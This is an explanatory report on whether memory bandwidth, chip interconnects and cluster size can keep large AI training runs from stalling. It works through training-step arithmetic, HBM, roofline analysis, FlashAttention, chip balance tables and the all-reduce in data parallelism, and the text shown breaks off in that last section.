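# Whether better memory, faster chip links and larger clusters can keep AI training from stalling

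## What a training run asks of its hardware, and what stalling would mean

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for neural network arithmetic. The common kinds are graphics processors (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator can multiply and add numbers faster than its memory, or a neighbouring chip, can deliver them. Engineers have responded with memory stacked beside the processor, fast links between chips, and warehouse-sized clusters. Whether these measures can keep training from stalling depends on how much arithmetic a training run needs, how much data must move to support it, and what counts as a stall.

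A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of small steps so that these probabilities fit the training text better. The steps are nearly alike, so a single step shows most of what the hardware has to do.

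### One training step

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on GPU clusters, divides a step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

In the forward pass, a batch of text, typically 4 million to 60 million tokens today, goes through the model from the first layer to the last. At each layer, the chip fetches the weights from memory, multiplies the incoming numbers by them, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. At the end, the software compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that came next and expresses the error as one number, the loss.

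The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to find each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In the forward pass, a weight w multiplied an incoming activation x and contributed w × x to the layer's output. In the backward pass, an error signal g comes back from the layer above. The gradient of w is g × x, and the signal sent to the layer below is g × w. The chip therefore needs w a second time, and it also needs x, which it must either store during the forward pass or recalculate.

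No single chip could get through such a batch in reasonable time. In the simplest arrangement, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Each copy produces its own gradients, and the chips must add these together before changing any weights, or the copies would no longer match. There is one gradient per parameter, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per gradient, each copy of a model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes of gradients at every step.

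The last step is to update the weights. A common optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to calculate the change to the weight. It applies the change to a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many changes are tiny and the 16-bit format BF16 would round away any smaller than about 0.2 per cent of the weight. The next forward pass can begin only after the update.

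The *Playbook* gives the storage that each of these quantities needs per parameter. The last column applies its figures to the 100-billion-parameter model.

| Quantity | Bytes per parameter | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 200 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 200 GB |
| Master weights (32-bit) | 4 | 400 GB |
| Adam's two averages (32-bit) | 8 | 800 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1.6 TB |

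Some training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which brings the total to 20 bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes. Either way, the model has to be spread over many chips before training starts.

The table omits activations because their size depends on the batch and the length of the texts as well as on the model. They can take up far more memory than everything else. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through a model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and a batch of 4 million tokens. Saving every intermediate result would take about 84 terabytes. Developers therefore save activations at only a few points and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. This saves memory but adds arithmetic, which is often a worthwhile trade because arithmetic capacity is the resource accelerators have most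 of. Developers can also split the batch into smaller pieces, process these one after another and add up the gradients before updating the model.

### Counting the operations

The single weight w also gives the standard rule for the cost of training. In the forward pass, each token requires one multiplication by w and one addition of the product to a running sum. That is two floating-point operations, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass requires two such pairs, one for the weight's gradient and one for the signal to the layer below, which makes 4 FLOP more. Hence:

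training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This rule depends on how operations are counted. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some measuring software counts the pair as one operation. Chip specifications usually count it as two, so mixing the conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

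Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each batch has 10 million tokens, the run has a million steps of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each.

The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the operation through which each token draws on the other tokens in the same text. By the textbook's estimate, the ratio of the omitted work to the rest is the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width. A model 8,192 numbers wide that trains on texts of 8,192 tokens therefore needs an eighth more operations than the rule predicts, and the omitted work equals the rest only when the texts reach around 64,000 tokens. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the rule with a detailed count for a published model of 405 billion parameters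 and found a gap of about 6 per cent.

A different correction matters more for many current models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The 6 then multiplies only the parameters that are active for a given token. The inactive ones still take up memory, so the model needs a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic.

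### Number formats and peak speed

A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP per second it can perform, according to its specification. The same chip has a different peak for each number format, so the figure means little without the format.

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits that set its rough size, and some mantissa bits that set its precision. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. The usual 4-bit format, as *4-bit floating point FP4* (2026) explains, has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, and its value is

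(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻ᵇ × (1 + m/2)

where s is the sign bit, e the exponent, m the mantissa bit and b a fixed offset. With b = 1, an exponent of 2 and a mantissa bit of 1 give 2 × 1.5 = 3. The format can express only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. (The two smallest values follow a special rule.)

Eight magnitudes are very few for a neural network. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor that stretches or shrinks the eight magnitudes to fit the numbers in the block. In NVIDIA's version, sixteen 4-bit numbers share one 8-bit factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits, plus a negligible amount for a factor that covers the whole matrix.

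Chips process narrow numbers faster for physical reasons. The same wires carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. The multiplier circuits are also smaller, because multiplying two mantissas means combining every digit of one with every digit of the other. *Quantization for LLM* puts the area of a 32-bit multiplier at about seven times that of a BF16 multiplier. Chip designers can use the freed area for more multipliers.

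As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits used for each value roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. For one generation of its chips, NVIDIA specifies twice the 16-bit speed at 8 bits, but four or six times the 16-bit speed at 4 bits, depending on the version of the chip.

Training never moves entirely to the narrow format. NVIDIA's researchers found that training failed to converge when they put every linear layer (the large weight multiplications) into 4 bits, so they kept some of those layers at higher precision. They also kept the master weights, the gradients and the optimiser's averages in 32 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a similar mix, with 4-bit inputs to the multiplications, 16-bit working weights, and 32 bits for the master copy, the averages and the gradient sums. This affects the balance between calculating and moving data, because going from 16 bits to 4 can multiply the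 peak speed by four or more but leaves the 12 bytes per parameter of master weights and averages unchanged.

### Utilisation, and what happens when a chip waits

Training runs never reach the peak speed of their chips. The usual measure of the shortfall is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the FLOP per second that the model's training strictly requires, divided by the peak speed of the chips in use. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) defines MFU in terms of tokens, as the number processed per second divided by the number a perfect system would process. That maximum is the combined peak speed of the chips divided by the FLOP per token, which is 6 times the number of parameters plus a term for attention.

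If the developer in the example has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips could together perform a step's 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 0.6 seconds. If the step in fact takes 1.5 seconds, MFU is 0.6 / 1.5, or 40 per cent.

The other 0.9 seconds can go to moving numbers from memory to the arithmetic units, sending gradients across the network, or waiting for some calculations to finish before others can start. Loading the training text is hardly ever the cause, because a batch of 10 million tokens at 4 bytes each is 40 megabytes, divided among all 10,000 chips. *MLSYSIM* (2026) models data-loading bottlenecks as the ratio of data demanded to data supplied. It treats the demand for text from storage as negligible and considers storage a possible bottleneck only for images, audio and video.

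Moving data does not slow training as long as the chip has other calculations to do in the meantime. The chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* in *How To Scale Your Model* treats this overlap as the key to performance across a cluster. If a step needs 0.6 seconds of calculation and 0.5 seconds of transfers, and the two overlap completely, the transfers add no time. If the transfers need 1.5 seconds, the step lasts at least that long. Chips with twice the peak speed would cut the calculation to 0.3 seconds, but with nothing else changed, the step would still take 1.5 seconds and MFU would drop from 40 to 20 per cent.

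By the same arithmetic, MFU can fall because chips wait longer or because the peak in the denominator went up, so reading it as a grade can mislead. The choice of peak can also mislead, since a developer who multiplies in 8 bits but divides by the 16-bit peak gets twice the MFU that the 8-bit peak would give for the same run. Erben and colleagues divide by the peak for the format used in training.

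A chip can also fall short of its peak while busy, because MFU leaves out the operations it spends recalculating activations. Recalculation saves memory but does not advance the training. A chip that repeats the whole forward pass performs 8 FLOP per parameter per token, of which only 6 count, so its MFU could not exceed 75 per cent even if it never waited.

With utilisation defined, the amount of training that a cluster delivers is a product of four factors:

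training compute = number of chips × peak speed × MFU × time

Erben and colleagues use this identity, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list it as one way for developers to estimate their training compute for regulators. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. The research group EleutherAI sets the same quantity equal to 6 × parameters × tokens, which links the compute the hardware delivers to the compute needed to train the model. In the example, 10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.5 million seconds (a little over 17 days) gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

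### Three things "stalling" can mean

In the everyday sense, training stalls when chips sit idle. This lowers MFU, so the run takes longer and costs more. At 20 per cent utilisation, the example run takes 35 days instead of 17, but it still finishes and produces the same model. Faster memory and faster links directly reduce this kind of stalling by shortening the data transfers that do not overlap with calculation.

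The time available also limits how large a run can be. Erben and colleagues put the usual length for the most advanced models at two to four months and think it unlikely that any will exceed a year. With time fixed, a larger run needs more chips or faster ones. But if a developer spreads the same batch over more chips, each chip has less arithmetic to overlap with its data transfers, and MFU tends to fall. Once doubling the number of chips halves MFU, the added chips provide no more training compute. Larger batches postpone this problem, up to the point where extra tokens in a batch teach the model little. Updates also have to follow one another, which limits a run however many chips it uses. If each update takes at least one second, fewer than 7.8 million fit into 90 days. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) derives a maximum size for training runs from constraints of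 this kind. This limit is separate from the problem of idle chips today, because a cluster can be busy nearly all the time on a run of one size and still be unable to complete a run a hundred times larger.

People also say AI is stalling when new models are no better than old ones. None of the four factors measures that. Hardware supplies operations, and what a model gains from them depends on the data, the model's design and the training method. Erben and colleagues recommend training compute as a stand-in for capability but stress that the connection is loose, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. They cite a method that tunes a finished model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the case they examined, it took roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the original training. The average gain on tests was small, but they judge that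 methods of this kind can considerably strengthen particular abilities. Better memory or faster links would have made almost no difference to a step that used so little compute.

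## High-bandwidth memory and the speed of a single chip

Slow memory can delay a chip's work even before slow links to other chips do. Accelerators keep weights, activations and the optimiser's averages in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A chip's actual speed depends on how quickly HBM delivers numbers and how much arithmetic the chip can do with each one.

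### How HBM is built

HBM is DRAM, like the memory in a laptop, and holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, but it is packaged differently. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe a stack as eight or twelve thin DRAM dies on top of a base die that contains logic circuits. Metal-filled holes through the dies, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals up the stack. More than a thousand wires join the stack to the processor. A circuit board has no room for so many, so the stack and processor sit on an interposer, a layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring.

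The bandwidth of a memory interface is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire. A module of ordinary DDR5 memory has 64 data wires, which carry about 51 gigabytes per second at 6.4 gigabits per second each. An HBM3E stack carries about 1 terabyte per second, mainly because it has sixteen times as many wires (1,024), each only slightly faster at about 8 gigabits per second.

The newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 wires per stack. AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, has twelve stacks, up from eight on its predecessor, for a total of 24,576 wires. According to ServeTheHome, each wire runs at about 7.6 gigabits per second, a little slower than before, so the increase in bandwidth to 23.3 terabytes per second comes entirely from having more wires. NVIDIA wanted faster wires for its 2026 chip, Rubin. The HBM4 standard specifies 8 gigabits per second, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia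 wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims* reports that NVIDIA asked its suppliers for 10. SemiAnalysis put NVIDIA's target at 22 terabytes per second for the whole chip, but heard that memory makers were struggling to meet it and expected the first shipments to be closer to 20. NVIDIA now specifies 19.2 terabytes per second.

The number of HBM stacks is also limited, because they have to sit right at the processor's edge and only two of the four edges are available. The other two carry the connections that leave the package. Manufacturers can put more dies in each stack instead, but a stack must be as tall as the processor next to it. The industry has raised the permitted height from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. Patel and colleagues expect this to be enough for sixteen layers of DRAM, while twenty would need still thinner dies or smaller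 gaps between them. Extra layers add capacity but not bandwidth, because the interface at the bottom of the stack does not get wider.

HBM's latency, the delay between a request and the arrival of the first data, is about the same as that of ordinary memory or slightly worse. Reading DRAM means opening a row of cells, amplifying their faint charges and selecting the right columns, and stacking the dies shortens none of these steps.

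Accelerators compensate for memory latency by requesting data long before they need it. The amount of data in transit must then equal bandwidth times latency. If the latency is half a microsecond, a chip with 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth needs almost 10 megabytes in transit at any moment. This is feasible in training because the order of the calculations rarely depends on their results, so software can schedule the transfers in advance.

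### What capacity does and what bandwidth does

Capacity determines how many chips it takes to hold a model. Excluding activations, the 100-billion-parameter example needs 1.6 terabytes, which would fill twenty H100s, NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte chip from 2022, but fit on six Rubins with 288 gigabytes each. With enough capacity, a developer can also store activations instead of recalculating them, which avoids extra computation. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites a recalculation method that reduces the memory needed by up to a factor of five but requires 20 per cent more computation.

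Patel and colleagues observe that each time HBM capacity grows, developers use larger models and longer texts, and drop memory-saving techniques, until the memory is full again.

Bandwidth determines how quickly a chip can read the data in its memory. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, and a Rubin needs 15 despite holding more than three times as much. A model must fit in memory for more bandwidth to help, and adding capacity beyond that does not make the chip read its data faster. NVIDIA's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory (141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*). Some calculations run over 40 per cent faster on the H200, while others run no faster.

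### The roofline rule

Whether a calculation speeds up with faster memory depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Suppose it performs F operations and moves B bytes between HBM and the processor. The arithmetic takes at least F / peak speed, and the transfers take at least B / bandwidth. If the two overlap completely, the total time is the longer of them. Dividing F by that time gives the roofline rule:

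attainable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × F/B)

On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, this is a line that slopes upward and then goes flat at the chip's peak speed. The corner lies where the intensity equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth, a ratio often called the chip's balance. Calculations to the left of the corner are memory-bound, and those to the right are compute-bound.

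*Data movement limits to frontier model training* compares the H100's arithmetic speed with its memory bandwidth for matrix multiplication. At 8-bit precision, the chip can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second (each counts as two FLOP) and move 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second to or from memory. It therefore has to perform about 299 multiply-accumulates per byte to stay busy.

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × K × N multiply-accumulates. At one byte per number, reading both inputs once and writing the result once moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

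bytes per multiply-accumulate = 1/M + 1/N + 1/K

If all three dimensions equal n, this is 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to 1/299 gives n ≈ 896. Multiplying two 896 × 896 matrices is therefore just enough work to keep an H100 at its peak speed, while multiplying two 448 × 448 matrices runs the chip at half that speed.

In training, two of the dimensions come from the weight matrix and the third is the number of tokens the chip processes at once. For weights of 8,192 × 8,192, the same formula gives about 320 tokens. With a single token, the chip performs less than one multiply-accumulate per byte and reaches about 0.3 per cent of its peak. This is why memory matters so much when a model generates text one token at a time.

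Rubin can perform 8.75 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second at 8 bits. The table compares the H100, Rubin, and an imaginary chip with Rubin's arithmetic speed and the H100's memory.

| Chip | Multiply-accumulates needed per byte | Side of square matrices | Tokens needed for 8,192 × 8,192 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 299 | 896 | 320 |
| Rubin | 456 | 1,370 | 510 |
| Rubin's arithmetic, H100's memory | 2,610 | 7,840 | 7,200 |

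On square matrices with sides of 1,370, the imaginary chip would reach only 17 per cent of its peak. It would be about 1.5 times as fast as an H100, although its arithmetic units are almost nine times as fast. For matrices of this size, most of the training speedup from faster arithmetic therefore depends on the improvement in HBM between 2022 and 2026. The improvement matters less for much larger matrices, because even the imaginary chip would reach its peak once every side exceeded about 7,840. Large language models have widths of around 10,000, but parallel training splits the matrices across chips, so each chip works with smaller ones.

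The formula assumes that each number is read from HBM only once. Chips cannot hold entire matrices beside their arithmetic units, so they calculate the result in square blocks. For a block with sides of t, each step brings in t numbers from each input matrix and performs t² multiply-accumulates, or t/2 per byte. To reach 456 per byte, Rubin needs blocks with sides of about 900, too big for any one of the chip's many small processors. Groups of processors therefore share the data they fetch through an on-chip cache. AMD's MI455X has a 192-megabyte cache, six times the size of its predecessor's. This cache delivers 54 terabytes per second, more than twice the bandwidth of the chip's HBM. A single read can also supply several processors at once.

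### Which parts of a transformer wait for memory

Large matrix products make up nearly all of the arithmetic in training, and with thousands of tokens per chip they are normally compute-bound. The steps between them are limited by memory bandwidth because they perform only a few operations on each number. In these steps, a transformer layer normalises its inputs (rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread), applies a simple function to every number halfway through, and adds its output to its input. Adding two 16-bit numbers, for example, takes one operation and moves 6 bytes, which limits Rubin to about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, less than a thousandth of its 16-bit peak.

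*Data movement limits to frontier model training* treats such steps as negligible because their arithmetic grows with the model's width and that of the matrix products grows with the square of the width. For operation counts this is right. For time it depends on the memory. Take a layer 8,192 numbers wide with the usual 12 × 8,192² weights. In the forward pass, each token needs about 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP of matrix products. Two normalisations, two additions and one function applied to a vector four times the layer's width together read or write the equivalent of 18 vectors of 8,192 numbers, or 295 kilobytes at 16 bits. With 8-bit matrix products running at peak speed, the times per token are:

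| Chip | Matrix products | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 810 ns | 88 ns |
| Rubin | 92 ns | 15 ns |
| Rubin's arithmetic, H100's memory | 92 ns | 88 ns |

The small steps add 11 per cent to the time on the H100 and 17 per cent on Rubin. With old memory, they would nearly double the time.

Attention can be worse. For every pair of tokens in a text, it computes a score from the first token's query and the second token's key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into shares that add up to one, which attention uses to average the tokens' value vectors. Each layer does this in many attention heads in parallel. A straightforward program writes all the scores to HBM, reads them back for the softmax, writes the shares and reads those back for the averaging. For a text of 8,192 tokens and 64 heads, the scores take up 8.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and so do the shares, so the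 four passes move 34 gigabytes. On Rubin, moving this data takes 1.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.55.

The optimiser's update also has a very low intensity. For each parameter, Adam reads the gradient, the master weight and two averages, then writes back the master weight, the averages and a new working weight. That is 28 bytes of traffic for perhaps a dozen operations, so the update is memory-bound. It hardly affects training speed, though, because it happens only once per batch and the chips can divide it among themselves. Updating 100 billion parameters takes less than a tenth of a millisecond when the work is spread over 10,000 H100s, in a step that lasts a second or more. Even on the minimum of twenty chips, it would take about 42 milliseconds.

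### Keeping intermediate results on the chip

Much of this traffic is avoidable. Chips run programs called kernels, and by default each kernel reads its inputs from HBM and writes its results back. Kernel fusion combines several steps into one kernel, so that intermediate results can stay on the chip. A matrix-multiplication kernel can apply the simple function to each result before writing it out, which removes a round trip to HBM. Another kernel can combine an addition with the normalisation that follows it. In the example, these two fusions cut the traffic from 18 vectors to 8, and the time on Rubin from 15 nanoseconds per token to 7. The saving in training is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the backward pass needs some of the intermediate results, which the chip must either save or recalculate.

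Google is also trying to overlap the steps it cannot remove with matrix multiplication. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a training chip, the TPU 8t, whose vector units are fast enough to compute normalisation and softmax while the matrix unit computes the next product.

Attention resists simple fusion. The softmax divides by a sum over all of a token's scores, so it seems to need the complete row before it can produce anything, and the rows are too long to keep on the chip for many tokens at once. FlashAttention, an algorithm that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, gets around this with running totals. It holds a block of queries on the chip and brings in the keys and values block by block. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (z) and a weighted sum of value vectors (o). When a new block arrives with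 scores s and values v, it updates them:

m′ = the larger of m and the highest new score

z′ = z × e^(m − m′) + Σ e^(s − m′)

o′ = o × e^(m − m′) + Σ e^(s − m′) × v

After the last block, o/z is the output. Suppose the first block contains scores of 1 and 3. Then m is 3 and z is e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.135. If the next block has a single score of 5, m rises to 5 and z becomes 1.135 × e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.154, the same as adding e⁻⁴, e⁻² and 1 directly. The result is therefore exact apart from rounding, and the chip never stores the table of scores.

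For the 8,192-token text, the queries, keys, values and outputs total about 0.5 gigabytes. That is the minimum that must move to or from HBM, compared with 34 gigabytes with the straightforward method. In the backward pass, FlashAttention recalculates the scores instead of loading them. It performs more operations than the straightforward method but finishes sooner, because memory bandwidth was limiting the speed of attention while some of the chip's arithmetic capacity went unused.

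### How chip balance has changed

The table uses speeds for ordinary "dense" matrices. The H100 speeds that NVIDIA lists are twice as high because they assume that half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern. The figures are the makers' own, including those from AMD and from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, except for the memory figures for the H200 and B200, which come from SemiAnalysis. The last two columns show peak speed divided by bandwidth, rounded to the nearest ten.

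| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit peak (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 8-bit peak (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | FLOP per byte, 16-bit | FLOP per byte, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | HBM2 | 32 GB | 0.9 | 0.125 | – | 140 | – |
| A100 (2020) | HBM2E | 80 GB | 2.0 | 0.31 | – | 150 | – |
| H100 (2022) | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 300 | 590 |
| H200 (2024) | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 210 | 410 |
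| B200 (2024) | HBM3E | 180 GB | 8.0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 280 | 560 |
| MI355X (2025) | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 310 | 630 |
| Ironwood (2025) | HBM3E | 192 GiB | 7.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 310 | 630 |
| MI455X (2026) | HBM4 | 432 GB | 23.3 | 5.0 | 20.1 | 210 | 860 |
| Rubin (2026) | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 210 | 910 |

At 16 bits, the two HBM4 chips need less arithmetic per byte than the H100 did four years earlier, but at 8 bits they need about 50% more. Both makers put most of their new arithmetic into narrow formats, so 8-bit speeds are more than four times the 16-bit speeds, compared with twice on older chips. Memory has therefore kept up with 16-bit arithmetic but not with the narrower formats that developers are moving to.

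Narrower numbers also take up fewer bytes, which eases the problem. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles Rubin's speed and halves the size of its inputs, so the matrices would not need to be any larger if the results were also 4-bit. But results are usually wider. If the chip writes them at 16 bits, square matrices need sides of about 2,730 to keep it busy at 4-bit speed, twice the 8-bit figure.

### The memory wall

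In 1995, before modern AI, William Wulf and Sally McKee gave the name "memory wall" to the idea that memory would fall ever further behind processors. Suppose a processor finds 80 per cent of its data in a cache and fetches the rest from DRAM. Once a fetch takes more than five times as long as an operation, memory alone limits the speed, and a faster processor doesn't help.

Gholami and colleagues revisited the prediction in 2024 with hardware data going back to the late 1990s. They found that over twenty years, the peak speed of server chips grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of the links between chips 30-fold. Every two years, peak speed grew by a factor of 3.0, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and link bandwidth by 1.4. They concluded that memory was increasingly the main bottleneck for AI, and that the widening gap would soon make larger models very hard to train.

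The chips in the table only partly fit this trend. From the V100 to Rubin, nine years apart, bandwidth grew 21-fold, or 2.0-fold every two years. Peak speed at 16 bits grew 32-fold, or 2.2-fold every two years, so the gap at a fixed format barely widened. Growth in speed reaches the factor of 3.0 only when 16-bit arithmetic on the V100 is compared with 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin. Two end points are a much cruder measure than a regression over many systems, but a slower widening is plausible for this period, since the twenty-year series starts well before HBM existed and Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold gain in speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the growth in speed per chip since 2015 at 1.6-fold a year, or 2.6-fold every two years, and says there is little or no room for number formats to shrink below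 4 bits. If that holds, smaller formats, the main source of the recent widening, can add little more to it.

The direct evidence from Gholami and colleagues also concerns serving models (running them for users), not training them. They timed three small language models on an ordinary Intel processor, handling one text at a time. BERT-Base and BERT-Large process all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates tokens one by one. GPT-2 was far slower than BERT-Base despite a similar size and number of operations, because it multiplied its weight matrices by single vectors and had to fetch every weight again for each token. The roofline rule predicts this slowdown. It also predicts that the problem fades when a chip handles many tokens at once, as Gholami and colleagues acknowledge for large batches and long prompts. Training always handles many tokens at once, so their experiment gives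 little reason to expect memory bandwidth to limit training's matrix products on a single chip.

Even for serving, the latest figures do not show memory falling further behind. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the capacity of the world's chips to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure of serving capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, so recent chips seem to have improved faster on these than on arithmetic.

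Google now designs separate chips for training and serving. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the two main chips in the company's eighth generation as "coming soon". The TPU 8i, for serving and reinforcement learning, has 8.6 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth. The TPU 8t, for large-scale training, can do about 25 per cent more 4-bit arithmetic per second but has only 6.5 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, less than Ironwood, the chip it succeeds. But its links to other chips are twice as fast as Ironwood's within a pod and up to four times as fast across the data centre.

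## Links between chips and the traffic of parallel training

Google gave up some memory bandwidth for faster links, which suits large training runs, where thousands of chips exchange results many times a second. How much they exchange depends on how the developer divides the work. A developer can split a matrix multiplication along the batch (data parallelism) or along the weight matrix (tensor parallelism). The developer can also assign whole multiplications to different chips, either layer by layer (pipeline parallelism) or expert by expert (expert parallelism). *Data movement limits to frontier model training* argues that these are the only four methods, if splitting up long texts counts as data parallelism. Large runs combine several of them.

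### Two tiers of network

Chips communicate over two kinds of network. Very fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, join chips into a scale-up domain. A slower scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the domains into a cluster. In the H100 generation, a domain was normally one server with eight chips. NVIDIA's later GB200 and GB300 racks each join 72 chips. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of a GB300 chip's links as 900 gigabytes per second in each direction inside the rack and 100 outside it.

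The current rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 chips. Counting both directions together, NVIDIA specifies 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each chip and 0.45 terabytes per second for its connections outside the rack. NVIDIA had earlier announced 3.6 terabytes per second for NVLink. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the change in October.

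The table gives bandwidth per chip in one direction. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links to comply with US export rules. The last column is the chip's 8-bit peak speed divided by the bandwidth of its fast links.

| System | Chips per domain | Fast links (GB/s) | Outside network (GB/s) | FLOP per byte on fast links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 server | 8 | 200 | 50 | 9,900 |
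| H100 server | 8 | 450 | 50 | 4,400 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 | 100 | 5,600 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,500 | 225 | 11,700 |

The fast links are four to nine times as fast as the outside network. Relative to its 8-bit arithmetic speed, Rubin has less link bandwidth than even the deliberately weakened H800, though relative to 16-bit speed it has nearly twice as much. Sul and colleagues note that from GB300 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 3.5-fold but link bandwidth only 1.67-fold, so they expect training to spend more of its time on communication.

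Google's domains are far larger. An Ironwood pod has up to 9,216 chips, and Google Cloud lists 1.2 terabytes per second of link bandwidth per chip, or 600 gigabytes per second each way. The TPU 8t doubles that bandwidth. NVIDIA's racks contain switches that connect any chip directly to any other, while a TPU connects only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip must pass through the chips between. Amazon uses a similar layout on a smaller scale, with 64 chips in a Trainium2 UltraServer.

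NVIDIA plans domains of 144, 576 and 1,152 chips. In July, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) mentioned rumours that the 144-chip rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028. NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not address the rumoured delay.

### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

In data parallelism, copies of the model work on different parts of the batch and add up their gradients before each update. They do this with an all-reduce, in which every chip contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum.

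A common method arranges the chips in a ring. With four chips, each divides its gradients into quarters and passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After three moves, each chip holds the finished sum for one quarter. Three more moves take the finished quarters round the ring. Every chip has then received six quarters, or 1.5 words per gradient (a word is one number, in whatever format). For N chips:

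words received per gradient = 2(N − 1)/N

As more chips join in summing an array, the data each chip must send quickly approaches twice the array's size. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* shows that no method needs less as long as the chips do the adding. Network switches that add the numbers in transit cut the traffic roughly in half.

The chips can also update the weights halfway through the exchange. Once a chip has the finished sums for its own portion of the gradients, it applies the optimiser to that portion and sends the other chips the new weights instead of the summed gradients. The traffic stays the same, and each copy of the model no longer needs its own full set of Adam's averages.

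The earlier example had 100 billion parameters, a batch of 10 million tokens and 10,000 chips. If the chips are H100s and each copy of the model occupies 80 of them, there are 125 copies, and each chip holds 1.25 billion parameters. In the all-reduce, each chip receives two 2-byte words for each of its parameters, or 5 gigabytes per update, which takes 0.1 seconds over InfiniBand. The backward pass takes 0.4 seconds at peak speed. It produces the last layer's gradients first, so the chips can send those while they calculate the rest, and the all-reduce need not add any time.

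A simple rule gives the point at which this stops working. The backward pass performs 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the all-reduce delivers about 4 bytes per parameter, so the parameters and the fours cancel out. The calculation is long enough to cover the transfer if

tokens per copy ≥ peak speed / network bandwidth

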